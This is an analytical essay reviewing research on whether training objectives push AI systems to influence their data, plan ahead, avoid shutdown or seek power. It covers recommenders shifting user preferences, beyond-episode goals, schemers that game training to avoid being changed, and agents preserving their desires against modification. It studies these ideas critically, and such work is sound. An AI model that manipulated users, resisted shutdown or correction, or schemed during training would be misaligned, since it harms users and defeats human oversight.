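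Ordinary supervised training treats each batch of data as given, so it uses only the direct term, even when the data depend on the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing loss "learning" and "steering".

Reinforcement learning includes the influence term. In the standard case, the reward for an episode depends on what happened in it, and the parameters matter only because they affect what happens. The direct term is therefore zero, and the whole gradient is

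E[R × Σ ∇log π(a | s)],

where R is the total reward and the sum runs over the actions in the episode. The algorithm does not need to know how the environment works, because the environment's own probabilities do not depend on θ and drop out of the formula.

### How the incentive can come back

Companies often retrain predictors on new data, some of which the previous version influenced. In the bank example, if the regulator first publishes a forecast of 0.6 and then repeatedly resets it to the latest failure rate, the forecast falls to 0.56, then 0.536, and approaches 0.5. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such an endpoint "performatively stable", because the model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the loss is well behaved enough and the data do not change too much in response to the model.

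A stable point need not have the lowest loss, and here it has the highest. With retraining, the model's influence on the data affects its later loss, but each round fits the latest data without rewarding the model for having shaped them. The forecasts still affect depositors, but as a by-product.

Selection among several models can supply the missing credit. Suppose many regulators publish forecasts for similar banks, and someone regularly replaces the least accurate forecasting models with copies of the most accurate. Models that happen to make extreme forecasts have an expected loss of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for those at the stable point, so their copies will tend to replace the others, even if no individual model uses the influence term.

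Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system's own behaviour changes the data. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learning algorithm would tend to pick the behaviour up given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

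In the first test, a model repeatedly guessed two random numbers that were both zero on average, so zero was the best guess at any single step. Guessing above 0.5 for one number added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at that step, but removed all randomness from the other number at the next step. In the second test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earned 0.5 more immediately, but cooperating raised the next reward by 1. The researchers set the discount factor to zero so that the algorithm would count only the immediate reward.

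Ordinary gradient-based training passed both tests, almost never giving up present performance for later gains. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. Large populations often failed the tests, even though the loss and rewards were unchanged.

Looking further ahead only partly explained the result. Without any population, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its moves, so its experience was mostly of cooperating after it had cooperated and defecting after it had defected. This made the two actions look about equally good, although defecting always gave a higher immediate reward. An algorithm designed to ignore later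 rewards can therefore still favour actions that bring them.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing users a topic made them more interested in it, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when accuracy was low.

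The team tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that other learners received the benefits of its influence. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the recommender. The learners were tiny by current standards, and the simulation guaranteed that recommendations would change users, so the results are weak evidence of how often real recommenders manipulate people. They do show that changing the training method can make a system pursue influence even if its objective stays the same.

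### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows where such an incentive could exist. It has a node for the system's decision, a node for its utility (the quantity it should maximize) and nodes for other variables. Arrows show which variables directly affect which others. In a diagram of a recommender whose utility is clicks, arrows run from the choice of posts to the user's opinions, from those opinions to clicks, and from the choice of posts directly to clicks.

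Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an "instrumental control incentive". Suppose the best choice of posts gets a click 15% of the time, partly because it has made the user angrier. Now imagine that the user sees the same posts but has the opinions that a neutral selection would have produced, and that the click rate falls to 10%. The difference shows that changing the user's opinions is one of the ways in which the choice earns clicks. In symbols, there is an incentive to control a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

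E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

given what the system observes. Here U is the utility, and U(X_d) is what it would be if X took the value it would have under some decision d, while all the other effects of the actual decision stayed the same.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits such an incentive if and only if it has a path of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. "Admits" means that at least one set of numerical relationships consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive. The incentive is therefore impossible without a path, but a path doesn't guarantee it. For example, if every available selection of posts changed opinions in exactly the same way, the system would gain nothing by choosing between them for their effect on opinions.

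The diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is, and the definition concerns optimal policies, which training may never find. The diagram's predictions also depend on its arrows being correct. If the designers don't know that posts affect opinions, they will leave out the important arrow from posts to opinions.

In a causal influence diagram of a predictor trained on a fixed dataset, no arrow runs from the prediction to the text, so the diagram shows no incentive to control the text or anything that might affect it. Training a predictor with the same loss function on live readers can require a different diagram. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) point out more generally in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that different algorithms and ways of training can lead to different diagrams. The wording of an objective therefore does not by itself determine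 what the objective rewards.

Designers can sometimes remove an arrow deliberately. The 2021 paper suggests rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing those preferences would not increase its reward, provided the separate model leaves out the effects of earlier posts. The recommender might still change users' preferences, but it would no longer have an incentive to do so.

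### Planning inside a predictor

Training on fixed data can still reward a model for developing useful internal computations. After the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, AI safety researchers discussed the example of a rhyming poem. "Orange" may look like the most natural next word, but few words rhyme with it, so a poet would probably choose another. A model that worked out how the poem might continue would give "orange" a lower probability and predict the actual text better. Training would therefore reward looking ahead, even though the model's predictions cannot affect the poem.

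One objection is that a perfect next-word predictor would gain nothing from looking ahead, because its probabilities would already account for every possible continuation. But trained models are imperfect, and looking ahead might improve their predictions. A stronger objection is that a model could learn which words are hard to rhyme instead of looking ahead. Text is also hard to predict more than a few words ahead, which limits how much a long search would help.

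Training gives transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, a second incentive. When a transformer processes a word, it can use the results of its computations on earlier words, so training can reward it for computing something now that will help only later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this "pre-caching" and contrasts it with "breadcrumbs", where the information that best predicts the next word also happens to help with later ones. Its experiments found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, but more in larger ones.

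Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained small transformers on children's stories and, in some of them, blocked the part of the gradient that rewards computations for helping with later words. These models had a loss of about 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normally trained ones, so preparing for later words matters a great deal even in simple stories. But in the larger model Gemma 2, the features that mainly served later predictions were less useful for guessing future words than those that served the next one. This suggests that much of the apparent lookahead in that model comes from breadcrumbs, which are features computed to predict the next word that also happen to help with later ones.

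To show that a model plans, researchers need evidence that its internal representation of a later word affects what it writes before that word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such evidence in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model began the second line of a couplet, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed those features or added others, the model often rewrote the whole line to suit the new ending. When they added features for a chosen word in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Haiku had also received further training after learning next-word prediction, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

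Results for other models are mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters chose correctly with any consistency. Strengthening the features for the later word made smaller models choose "an" much more often when it was correct. When writing couplets, however, even the large models did little to prepare for the rhyme.

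Different measurement methods may explain some of the disagreement. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found information about the coming rhyme in the internal activity of three model families at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The task matters too. In small-scale experiments, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models prepared for only the next few tokens when generating text from a formal grammar, but for much later ones when finding a path.

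All this planning concerns words within a text. During training on fixed data, a language model predicts "an" because the author probably wrote "accountant" next, and the prediction has no effect on what the author wrote. When the same model later generates text, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so the same computation makes "accountant" more likely to follow. A model can therefore learn to plan towards a word from training that never rewarded it for influencing anything.

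### How much room an objective leaves

Some AI safety researchers distinguish predictors from agents by their "instrumentality", the extent to which a system takes intermediate steps to achieve something else. On this view, a system seems like an agent mainly because it takes such steps. One could describe a predictor as having a utility function that ranks accurate predictions highest, but this would be misleading if the predictor never does anything to make accurate predictions easier.

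Training objectives differ in how much room they leave for intermediate steps. A predictor that receives a score for each word immediately has no opportunity to act in the world first. An agent playing a long game may have to make thousands of moves before it receives any reward, so almost everything it learns to do is an intermediate step.

Many objectives fall in between. In the tea and coffee example, suppose the model writes the passage itself and receives a reward at the end for how predictable the whole passage was. Choosing "tea" every time would now increase its reward, because the choice affects what comes next. The model would have even more room for intermediate steps if it had to explore a building and question people before making its prediction. It might then learn to collect evidence, or to deceive a guard who would not let it in.

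Developers now commonly train language models by reinforcement learning after the models have learned to predict text. When the reward depends on a complete answer or the result of a long task with tools, training can favour early words or computer actions because of the later ones they lead to. The fixed-data argument applies only to the first stage of training, so it should not be used to draw conclusions about the finished system.

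### Effects after the episode ends

Even reinforcement learning rewards an agent only for its effects within a limited period. Suppose an agent runs a shop, each training episode lasts one day and the reward is that day's profit. Spending $10 on advertising today would bring in an extra $50 tomorrow, but it reduces today's reward by $10, so training discourages it. If each episode lasted two days and rewards were not discounted, advertising on the first day would raise the total reward by $40. The one-day objective also gives the agent no incentive to build up savings or to prevent anyone from switching it off overnight.

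The relevant period is the one over which training compares results, which may differ from the period the designers intended. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, the learners' algorithm counted only the immediate reward, but selection within the population favoured learners whose earlier choices had put them in a better position.

A learned goal can also extend beyond the period that training rewards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such goals "beyond-episode goals". The shop agent might learn to pursue profit with no time limit. If no action available in training traded today's profit against tomorrow's, it would earn the same reward as an agent that only wanted to make money today. The two agents would behave differently only when such a choice arose, perhaps after deployment. The agent with the longer-term goal would then have reasons to advertise, save and stay switched on.

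If training includes such choices, an agent that openly pursues long-term profit will score worse, and training will tend to change its goal. The exception is a schemer, which would maximize each day's profit to avoid being changed. Such an agent is possible but not necessarily likely, because an agent that only wants to make money today earns the same reward without having to work out how training will affect it.

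The fixed-data example does not rule out side-behaviours after training. If training on recorded text produced a planner with a long-term goal, that planner could have reasons to influence the world once people used it, even though influence had never reduced its loss. Anyone who expects this has to explain why training would produce such a planner when a system that only predicts text could achieve the same loss.

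## Do most reward functions favour the same means?

Some objectives favour an agent that stays switched on and others do not. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of which kind is more common in reinforcement learning. They hold an environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask what the best policy does under most of the variations. An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumed that an agent's utility depends on resources. Turner and colleagues derive their results from the layout of the environment, without this assumption.

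### Measuring power

Their environments are finite Markov decision processes, each with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the chosen action. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function R gives every state a number. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient agent. V_R(s, γ) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can collect from state s.

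For example, a robot at the entrance to a building can either switch itself off for good or walk into a hallway. From the hallway it can enter a library, a garden or a workshop, where it stays forever. Suppose each state has its own random reward, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from a given state:

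POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot change. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step. A robot that is off receives the same reward forever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the robot's POWER is 1/2. In the hallway, the robot can choose the best of three rooms. The highest of n such random rewards is n/(n + 1) on average, so the robot's POWER there is 3/4.

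By this measure, walking into the hallway counts as seeking power compared with switching off. Entering the garden then lowers the robot's POWER from 3/4 to 1/2, because it can no longer reach the other two rooms. The theory therefore does not predict that agents hoard power. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal guide to the theory, Turner compares agents to consumers, who gain money in order to spend it.

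### Counting reward functions

Suppose that the robot is so patient that only its final state matters, and that the four possible final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and one of the rooms has it in the other 18. If every order is equally likely, staying on is optimal with probability 18/24, or 3/4. Any four different numbers would give the same answer, because the optimal choice depends only on which state has the highest reward.

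This 3/4 is a probability, whereas the hallway's POWER of 3/4 is an average reward. Squaring all the random rewards would lower the POWER to 3/5 but leave the probability unchanged.

A less patient robot also cares about the hallway's own reward. With uniform random rewards, staying on is better if

(1 − γ) × (hallway's reward) + γ × (best room's reward) > (reward for being off).

The reward for being off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that the left side exceeds it equals the left side's average, which is 1/2 + γ/4. A robot that ignores future rewards (γ = 0) is equally likely to prefer either action. At γ = 0.9 the probability of staying on is 0.725, and it approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

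In 6 of the 24 orders, the best policy is to switch off immediately. These orders are counterexamples to the necessity claim, so a theorem about most reward functions cannot show that every fixed objective favours staying on.

The garden, like being off, is the best final state in only 6 orders, so nothing in the count is special to being off. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that could idle in the centre of a room, since their results imply that it will tend not to stay in that exact spot. Switching off differs from entering the garden only in what the robot gives up, because at the entrance all three rooms are still available.

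### The two main theorems

Turner and colleagues generalize the count by defining "most" in terms of orbits. A reward function's orbit contains every function that results from rearranging its rewards among the states. The statement X ≥most Y means that, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make X greater than Y as make Y greater than X. The full definition covers probability distributions over reward functions, with a single function as a special case.

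Visit distributions provide a way to compare the options available from different states. A policy's visit distribution records how often the agent can expect to be in each state, with later visits discounted. F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from state s. It "contains a copy" of F(s′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every member of F(s′) into a member of F(s). For everything an agent can do from s′, it can then do something with the same structure from s.

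**More options mean more power.** Whenever F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), the following holds at every discount factor:

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).

**Preserving options tends to be optimal.** Let P(s, a, γ) be the probability that action a is optimal in state s. If the visit distributions available after action a contain a copy of those available after action b, and the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking those actions in s, then

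P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, b, γ).

The main step in both proofs is to exchange the rewards of matching states. When a reward function makes b better than a, this exchange produces another function in the same orbit that makes a better than b. Different functions favouring b produce different functions favouring a, so those favouring b can never be in the majority.

The condition about copies is hard to satisfy at every discount factor. Even the robot fails it, because it can switch off in one step but needs two to reach any room. This difference in timing does not matter for agents that maximise only their long-run average reward, and for these Turner and colleagues prove a separate theorem that compares only where the agent can end up. They apply it to the video game Pac-Man, where touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while survival leaves thousands of other endings open. For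 most reward functions, such an agent does best by avoiding the ghost, even though few of those functions resemble the game's real score.

The two theorems do not imply that most agents go wherever power is greatest. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner credits Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with noticing this. Suppose a student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. The student can still go to college after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers open. But if only careers carry rewards and each is equally likely to be the best, going straight to college is optimal two times out of three. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an environment with the same probabilities, where the action that is optimal with probability 2/3 leads to a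 POWER of 2/3 and the action that is optimal with probability 1/3 leads to a POWER of 3/4. Tarsney adds that in many situations, no relevant notion of power ranks an agent's options.

### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that a designer could easily reverse the count. Thorstad's Dreamland Problem replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within this network but can never leave it.

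Suppose we replace the robot's off state with 1,000 off states and leave the three final states that require entering the building unchanged. There are now 1,003 possible final states, so by the same reasoning as before, staying out of Dreamland is optimal with probability 3/1003, or about 0.3%.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem could reply in two ways. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second reply, but defenders who make it must abandon the style of argument that produced the figure of 3/4.

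The answer about sophisticated agents is the better one. If all 1,000 states must have the same reward, they count as one outcome and the probability returns to 3/4. But if the robot's goal doesn't distinguish between the library, the garden and the workshop, those rooms also count as one outcome, and the probability falls to 1/2. The result therefore depends on which differences are likely to affect an agent's reward. Many of the goals people give robots concern the world outside the robot, and for those goals, counting sheep is probably no better than being off. That is a good reason to expect such robots to stay on, but it depends on knowing their goals and doesn't follow from the theorem.

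### Agents that do not maximize

The original theorems cover only optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that optimality is unnecessary. It considers any procedure that takes an adjustable input θ, such as a utility function, and chooses each outcome with some probability.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A procedure is retargetable from A to B in n ways if, for every input θ that makes it favour A, n shuffles of θ make it favour B instead. The shuffled inputs must all be permissible and distinct. Each orbit then contains at least n times as many inputs that favour B as inputs that favour A. The robot is retargetable in three ways, because the reward for being off can be swapped with the reward for any of the three rooms. This gives the same 3-to-1 majority as the count,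 whereas the original theorem guarantees only that the rewards favouring being off do not outnumber those favouring a room.

The theorem also applies to satisficers, which choose at random among outcomes that are good enough. Suppose the robot accepts any final state with a reward of at least 3. In 12 of the 24 orders, being off is not good enough, so the robot always stays on. In the other 12, being off and one room are both good enough, so it stays on half the time. Overall it stays on with probability 3/4, the same as the maximizer. The probability is also 3/4 for a robot that seeks the worst outcome and for one that picks a final state at random.

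Choosing an outcome at random is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. Reaching most destinations takes skill, so we can conclude little from the theorem about a system that lacks it.

They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items while avoiding traps. Far more screens are reachable outside the first room than inside it, so a procedure that could choose freely among final screens would usually leave. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train a policy that leaves the room, whatever values the designers give the items. It is therefore not retargetable in the relevant sense. An algorithm that can reach a sword three rooms away might be retargetable. If it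 stays in the first room for the key because keys are worth more than swords, swapping the two values makes it go to the sword instead.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train an agent for many different tasks. They infer that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power. They present the link to real-world agents as speculation, and they also assume that different rewards would instil different internal goals.

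Turner and Tadepalli's discussion also shows how much depends on what one shuffles. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's first move is one of five actions. Suppose only climbing down the ladder keeps it alive. If one shuffles rewards among actions, a procedure that takes the action with the highest reward chooses one of the other four in 80% of cases, and the agent dies. If one shuffles rewards among final outcomes, most shuffles favour survival, because a living agent can reach more of them. The theorem is valid in both cases but gives opposite predictions. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying and also less useful, which is reasonable if designers want agents that achieve results. But one would still have to establish whether a particular trained network chooses by outcomes.

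### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar address this more directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they treat as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, the game CoinRun rewards the agent for reaching a coin, but during training the coin was always at the end of the level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" belong to the set.

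The agent then enters a new situation in which it can shut down or continue. It has never visited the shutdown state or any other state that it can now reach. Training therefore doesn't constrain the rewards that its goal assigns to those states, and shuffling them always produces another goal compatible with training. If the agent can keep returning to n of the reachable states and is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

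For a robot trained elsewhere and new to the building, n is 3 and the guaranteed share is again 3/4. The true share would be much higher, because Krakovna and Kramar let the agent collect the shutdown reward only once. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room forever is worth nine times the room's reward, so shutting down is optimal only if its reward is more than nine times that of the best room. With uniform random rewards, this happens less than once in 2,900 cases. When being off earned its reward at every step, the robot preferred it 27.5% of the time. Most of the difference comes from counting the shutdown reward only once, not from anything the agent learned.

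Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative. If the robot lost a point at each step while on and lost none while off, switching off would be the best policy.

Krakovna and Kramar's most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every member equally likely. Their own CoinRun example counts against this. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level as usual. An agent with arbitrary values for unfamiliar states would have had no particular reason to go there. This agent had learned the wrong goal, but it carried a simple pattern over from training. Whether such an agent would resist shutdown depends on the pattern. They list random selection among the simplifying assumptions they would like future work to relax or test.

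### Thorstad's objections and the extensions

Thorstad calls the Dreamland problem a failure of *threat durability*, meaning that a simple change removes the danger. The extensions do not solve this problem. A satisficer with 1,000 sheep-counting states to choose from would mostly count sheep. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent could keep returning to the states in Dreamland, so those states would have the same advantage as the rooms. A patient agent with a random compatible goal would again stay out of Dreamland with a probability of about 3/1003.

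#### Premise shifting

Thorstad also objects that the theorems do not establish the claim on which the argument about catastrophe depends. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and it holds that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and apply them to shutdown. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

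Their definition of power does not fill the gap. An agent gains power in their sense when it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales. A preference for open options does not clearly favour removing humans either. Thorstad reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that a world with fewer agents to interact with may offer fewer options.

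This objection also applies to the extensions. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficers avoid an early end, and Krakovna and Kramar's agents avoid shutdown, but neither result concerns taking control from anyone. The objection matters much less to whether optimization produces general-purpose means, because staying switched on is one of those means, so a sound theorem about shutdown would still be significant.

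#### Motivational inertness

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and shuffled versions of those values don't affect what it does. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he also considers blackmail and murder, most shuffles favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

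Designers do not choose reward functions at random, which weakens one defence that could be made of the theorems, that they describe a population of possible agents from which designers draw. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem "designer neutrality": the theorems at most show what would happen if nobody used any judgement. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

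Turner and Tadepalli's extension covers many more ways of choosing but still counts each shuffled input once, so the objection mostly stands. Krakovna and Kramar's extension does address it, because it replaces the orbit with the goals that a particular training run does not rule out. The dispute then depends on how training generalizes. In Thorstad's example, his upbringing has taught him a general concern for other people, which covers crimes he has never considered. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training teaches an agent nothing about states it has not visited. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and simply counting goals cannot show where, because training produces some goals more easily than others.

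In his example, Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to learn enough about morality to see that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity. But an agent could learn this without acting on it, and the two sides disagree about whether training produces the motivation to act. His objection shows that the count does not support a high probability of shutdown avoidance, but the objection does not support a low probability either.

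### Turner's reassessment

The harshest criticism of the original theorems now comes from Turner himself. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that the paper gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. He had argued in 2022 that reward need not become the agent's goal. A theorem about policies that are optimal for a reward function may therefore reveal little about the policy that training with that function produces.

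Richard Ngo made a related criticism in an online discussion with Turner, arguing that optimal policies differ in kind from skilled ones. For example, the best possible arrangement of neurons for human reproductive success would probably include vast knowledge at birth, but this doesn't help predict what people do. An optimal policy for a complicated environment is like a complete list of answers, whereas a trained network has limited knowledge and computation. Ngo added that he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, yet was confident that AlphaStar, an AI system trained to play it, would not take over the world.

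Ngo also doubted that the goals agents learn resemble reward functions. Neural networks might, for instance, be good at learning to follow rules and bad at learning to plan towards outcomes. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then score well without pursuing general-purpose means.

Turner at first defended the theorems as a simplified model. He replied that understanding the optimum was a first step, and that a reasonably capable agent could often see that other options served its goal better than shutting down. He later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that ignoring the criticism had been a serious error that made his work much less useful.

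He still thinks the theorems are informative about a system that plans with an internal utility function over outcomes as the system itself represents them. He also considers the later work on retargetability more realistic, because it doesn't assume optimal policies. On this reading, the 3/4 figure for the robot applies only if training has already produced a planner, the planner represents the three rooms as different outcomes, and its goal is no more likely to favour being off than being in any one of the rooms.

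## Can we predict an agent's means without knowing its goals?

Turner and his colleagues proved their theorems for agents that collect rewards step by step. Philosophers have since asked, more generally, whether we can predict which means an agent will choose if we know only that it chooses suitable means to its ends. They use decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty.

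*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2015) made an early attempt, using a model of a world divided into regions. In Tarsney's summary, the agent decides at each step how to distribute its resources over the regions, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources the agent gains. An agent that cares about only one region may do best by taking resources from the others. But resources are useful here because of the model's rules, so the result is limited to worlds that work in roughly the same way.

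### Random desires

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) assumes much less about the world. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. He gives each way the world might turn out a number, which is higher the better that outcome would satisfy Sia's desires. He draws these numbers at random, each independently of the others. All the numbers have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it.

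Sia chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is

Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

where D(W) is the number for outcome W and P_A(W) is the probability of W if Sia takes action A.

Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two actions. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent random numbers, each symmetric around the same average, so the difference is symmetric around zero. If Sia's only options are to survive or be destroyed, and no further decisions follow, it is equally likely to choose either.

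It follows that no action in a one-off decision has more than a 50% chance of being the best, because an action must beat every rival to be the best and has only an even chance of beating any particular one. Gallow also proves that each of n available actions has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three actions. Gallow assumes here that outcomes include which action Sia took, so that Sia can care about that too.

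Between these limits, there is a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. Gallow proves this for normally distributed desires, measuring how little an action leaves to chance by √(Σ P_A(W)²), which equals 1 when the outcome is certain. Suppose one action has a certain outcome and two others each have two equally likely outcomes, all of them different. The value of each uncertain action is an average of two random numbers, which varies less than a single one, so the certain action is more often far above or far below the rest. It is the best action about 37% of the time, compared with 32% for each of the others, and it is also the most likely to be the worst.

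Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. Self-improvement may leave more to chance, because Sia cannot foresee what a more intelligent version of itself would choose.

He also rejects the suggestion that low costs would lead a superintelligence to pursue every useful thing. A cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is assuming something about the agent's desires.

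#### Keeping choices and desires

Decisions made in several steps produce two more biases, one of which is towards keeping choices open. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends as soon as it takes one. If its desires are equally likely to favour any of the ten, it has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that commit to a complete plan at the start and in agents that decide afresh at each step.

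The same reasoning favours keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will soon choose between a and b, but can first adopt new desires that would certainly make it choose a. If it keeps its present desires, it can choose whichever it prefers, but if it changes them, it gets only a. Even if Sia also cares about which desires it ends up with, keeping its present ones is best two times out of three when the values of the relevant outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution.

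Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of convergent means. He notes that it could make Sia unlikely to let people shut it down if they plan to change its desires. But he has shown the bias only in simple cases, and other features of a real decision could outweigh it.

An agent biased towards keeping its choices open may still risk its life, as Gallow illustrates with Russian roulette. Suppose Sia can walk away or play a round that kills it one time in six. If only one round is on offer, each choice is equally likely to be best. Now suppose that if Sia survives, it can walk away or play once more. Two of the three possible plans begin with playing, and if Sia's desires are normally distributed, walking away immediately is best only about 36% of the time. This seems absurd because most people strongly prefer to live, whereas Sia's desires are random, so death is no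 worse on average than any other outcome.

### Plans that share a first step

When a draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023) appeared online, a reader objected that comparing one complete plan with another overlooks what the best plans have in common. Any two plans may be equally likely to be the better one, the reader argued, even though nearly all the best plans begin the same way.

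A small decision tree illustrates the objection. An agent must move a dial that starts at zero. It first chooses whether to fit a lever, then pushes the dial up or down.

| First step | Second step | Final reading |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the lever off | Push up | +1 |
| Leave the lever off | Push down | −1 |
| Fit the lever | Push up | +10 |
| Fit the lever | Push down | −10 |

Suppose half of all agents want the highest possible reading and the other half want the lowest. For any two plans, half the agents prefer one and half prefer the other. For example, agents that want a low reading prefer +1 to +10. Yet every agent's best plan begins by fitting the lever.

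The reader's example was an agent that could improve its technology before making a great many small changes to the world. Gallow replied that he did not know what an agent with random desires would tend to do in that case. If improving technology gave the agent more choices later, more plans would begin with that step, which would make the agent more likely to take it. But those plans might also be less predictable, which would make the agent less likely to choose them. The reader answered that one could design the example to remove both effects. The dial example does this, because two plans follow each first step and every outcome is certain.

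The reader is right that we learn little about first steps by comparing pairs of plans. But the lever's advantage in this example comes from the agents' goals. If the four readings had independent random values, as in Gallow's model, the best one would require the lever only half the time. An agent that wanted a reading of exactly +1 would always leave the lever off. Many of the goals people give machines are to maximize or minimize something, such as profit or errors. Better tools are often useful for those goals, but we have to know something about the goals to predict this.

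### Power as a wider range of possibilities

Tarsney finds more support for instrumental convergence by comparing the positions that actions lead to. Each position lets the agent choose among certain "lotteries", or probability distributions over final outcomes. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney's "random agent" maximizes expected utility under a randomly drawn utility function. He allows any probability distribution over utility functions that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes must not change how likely a function is, the distribution must not rule out any region of possible utilities, and the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

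He then defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two positions, one of which ranks higher in power. Power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution he allows.

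| Position A has more power than B if ... | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
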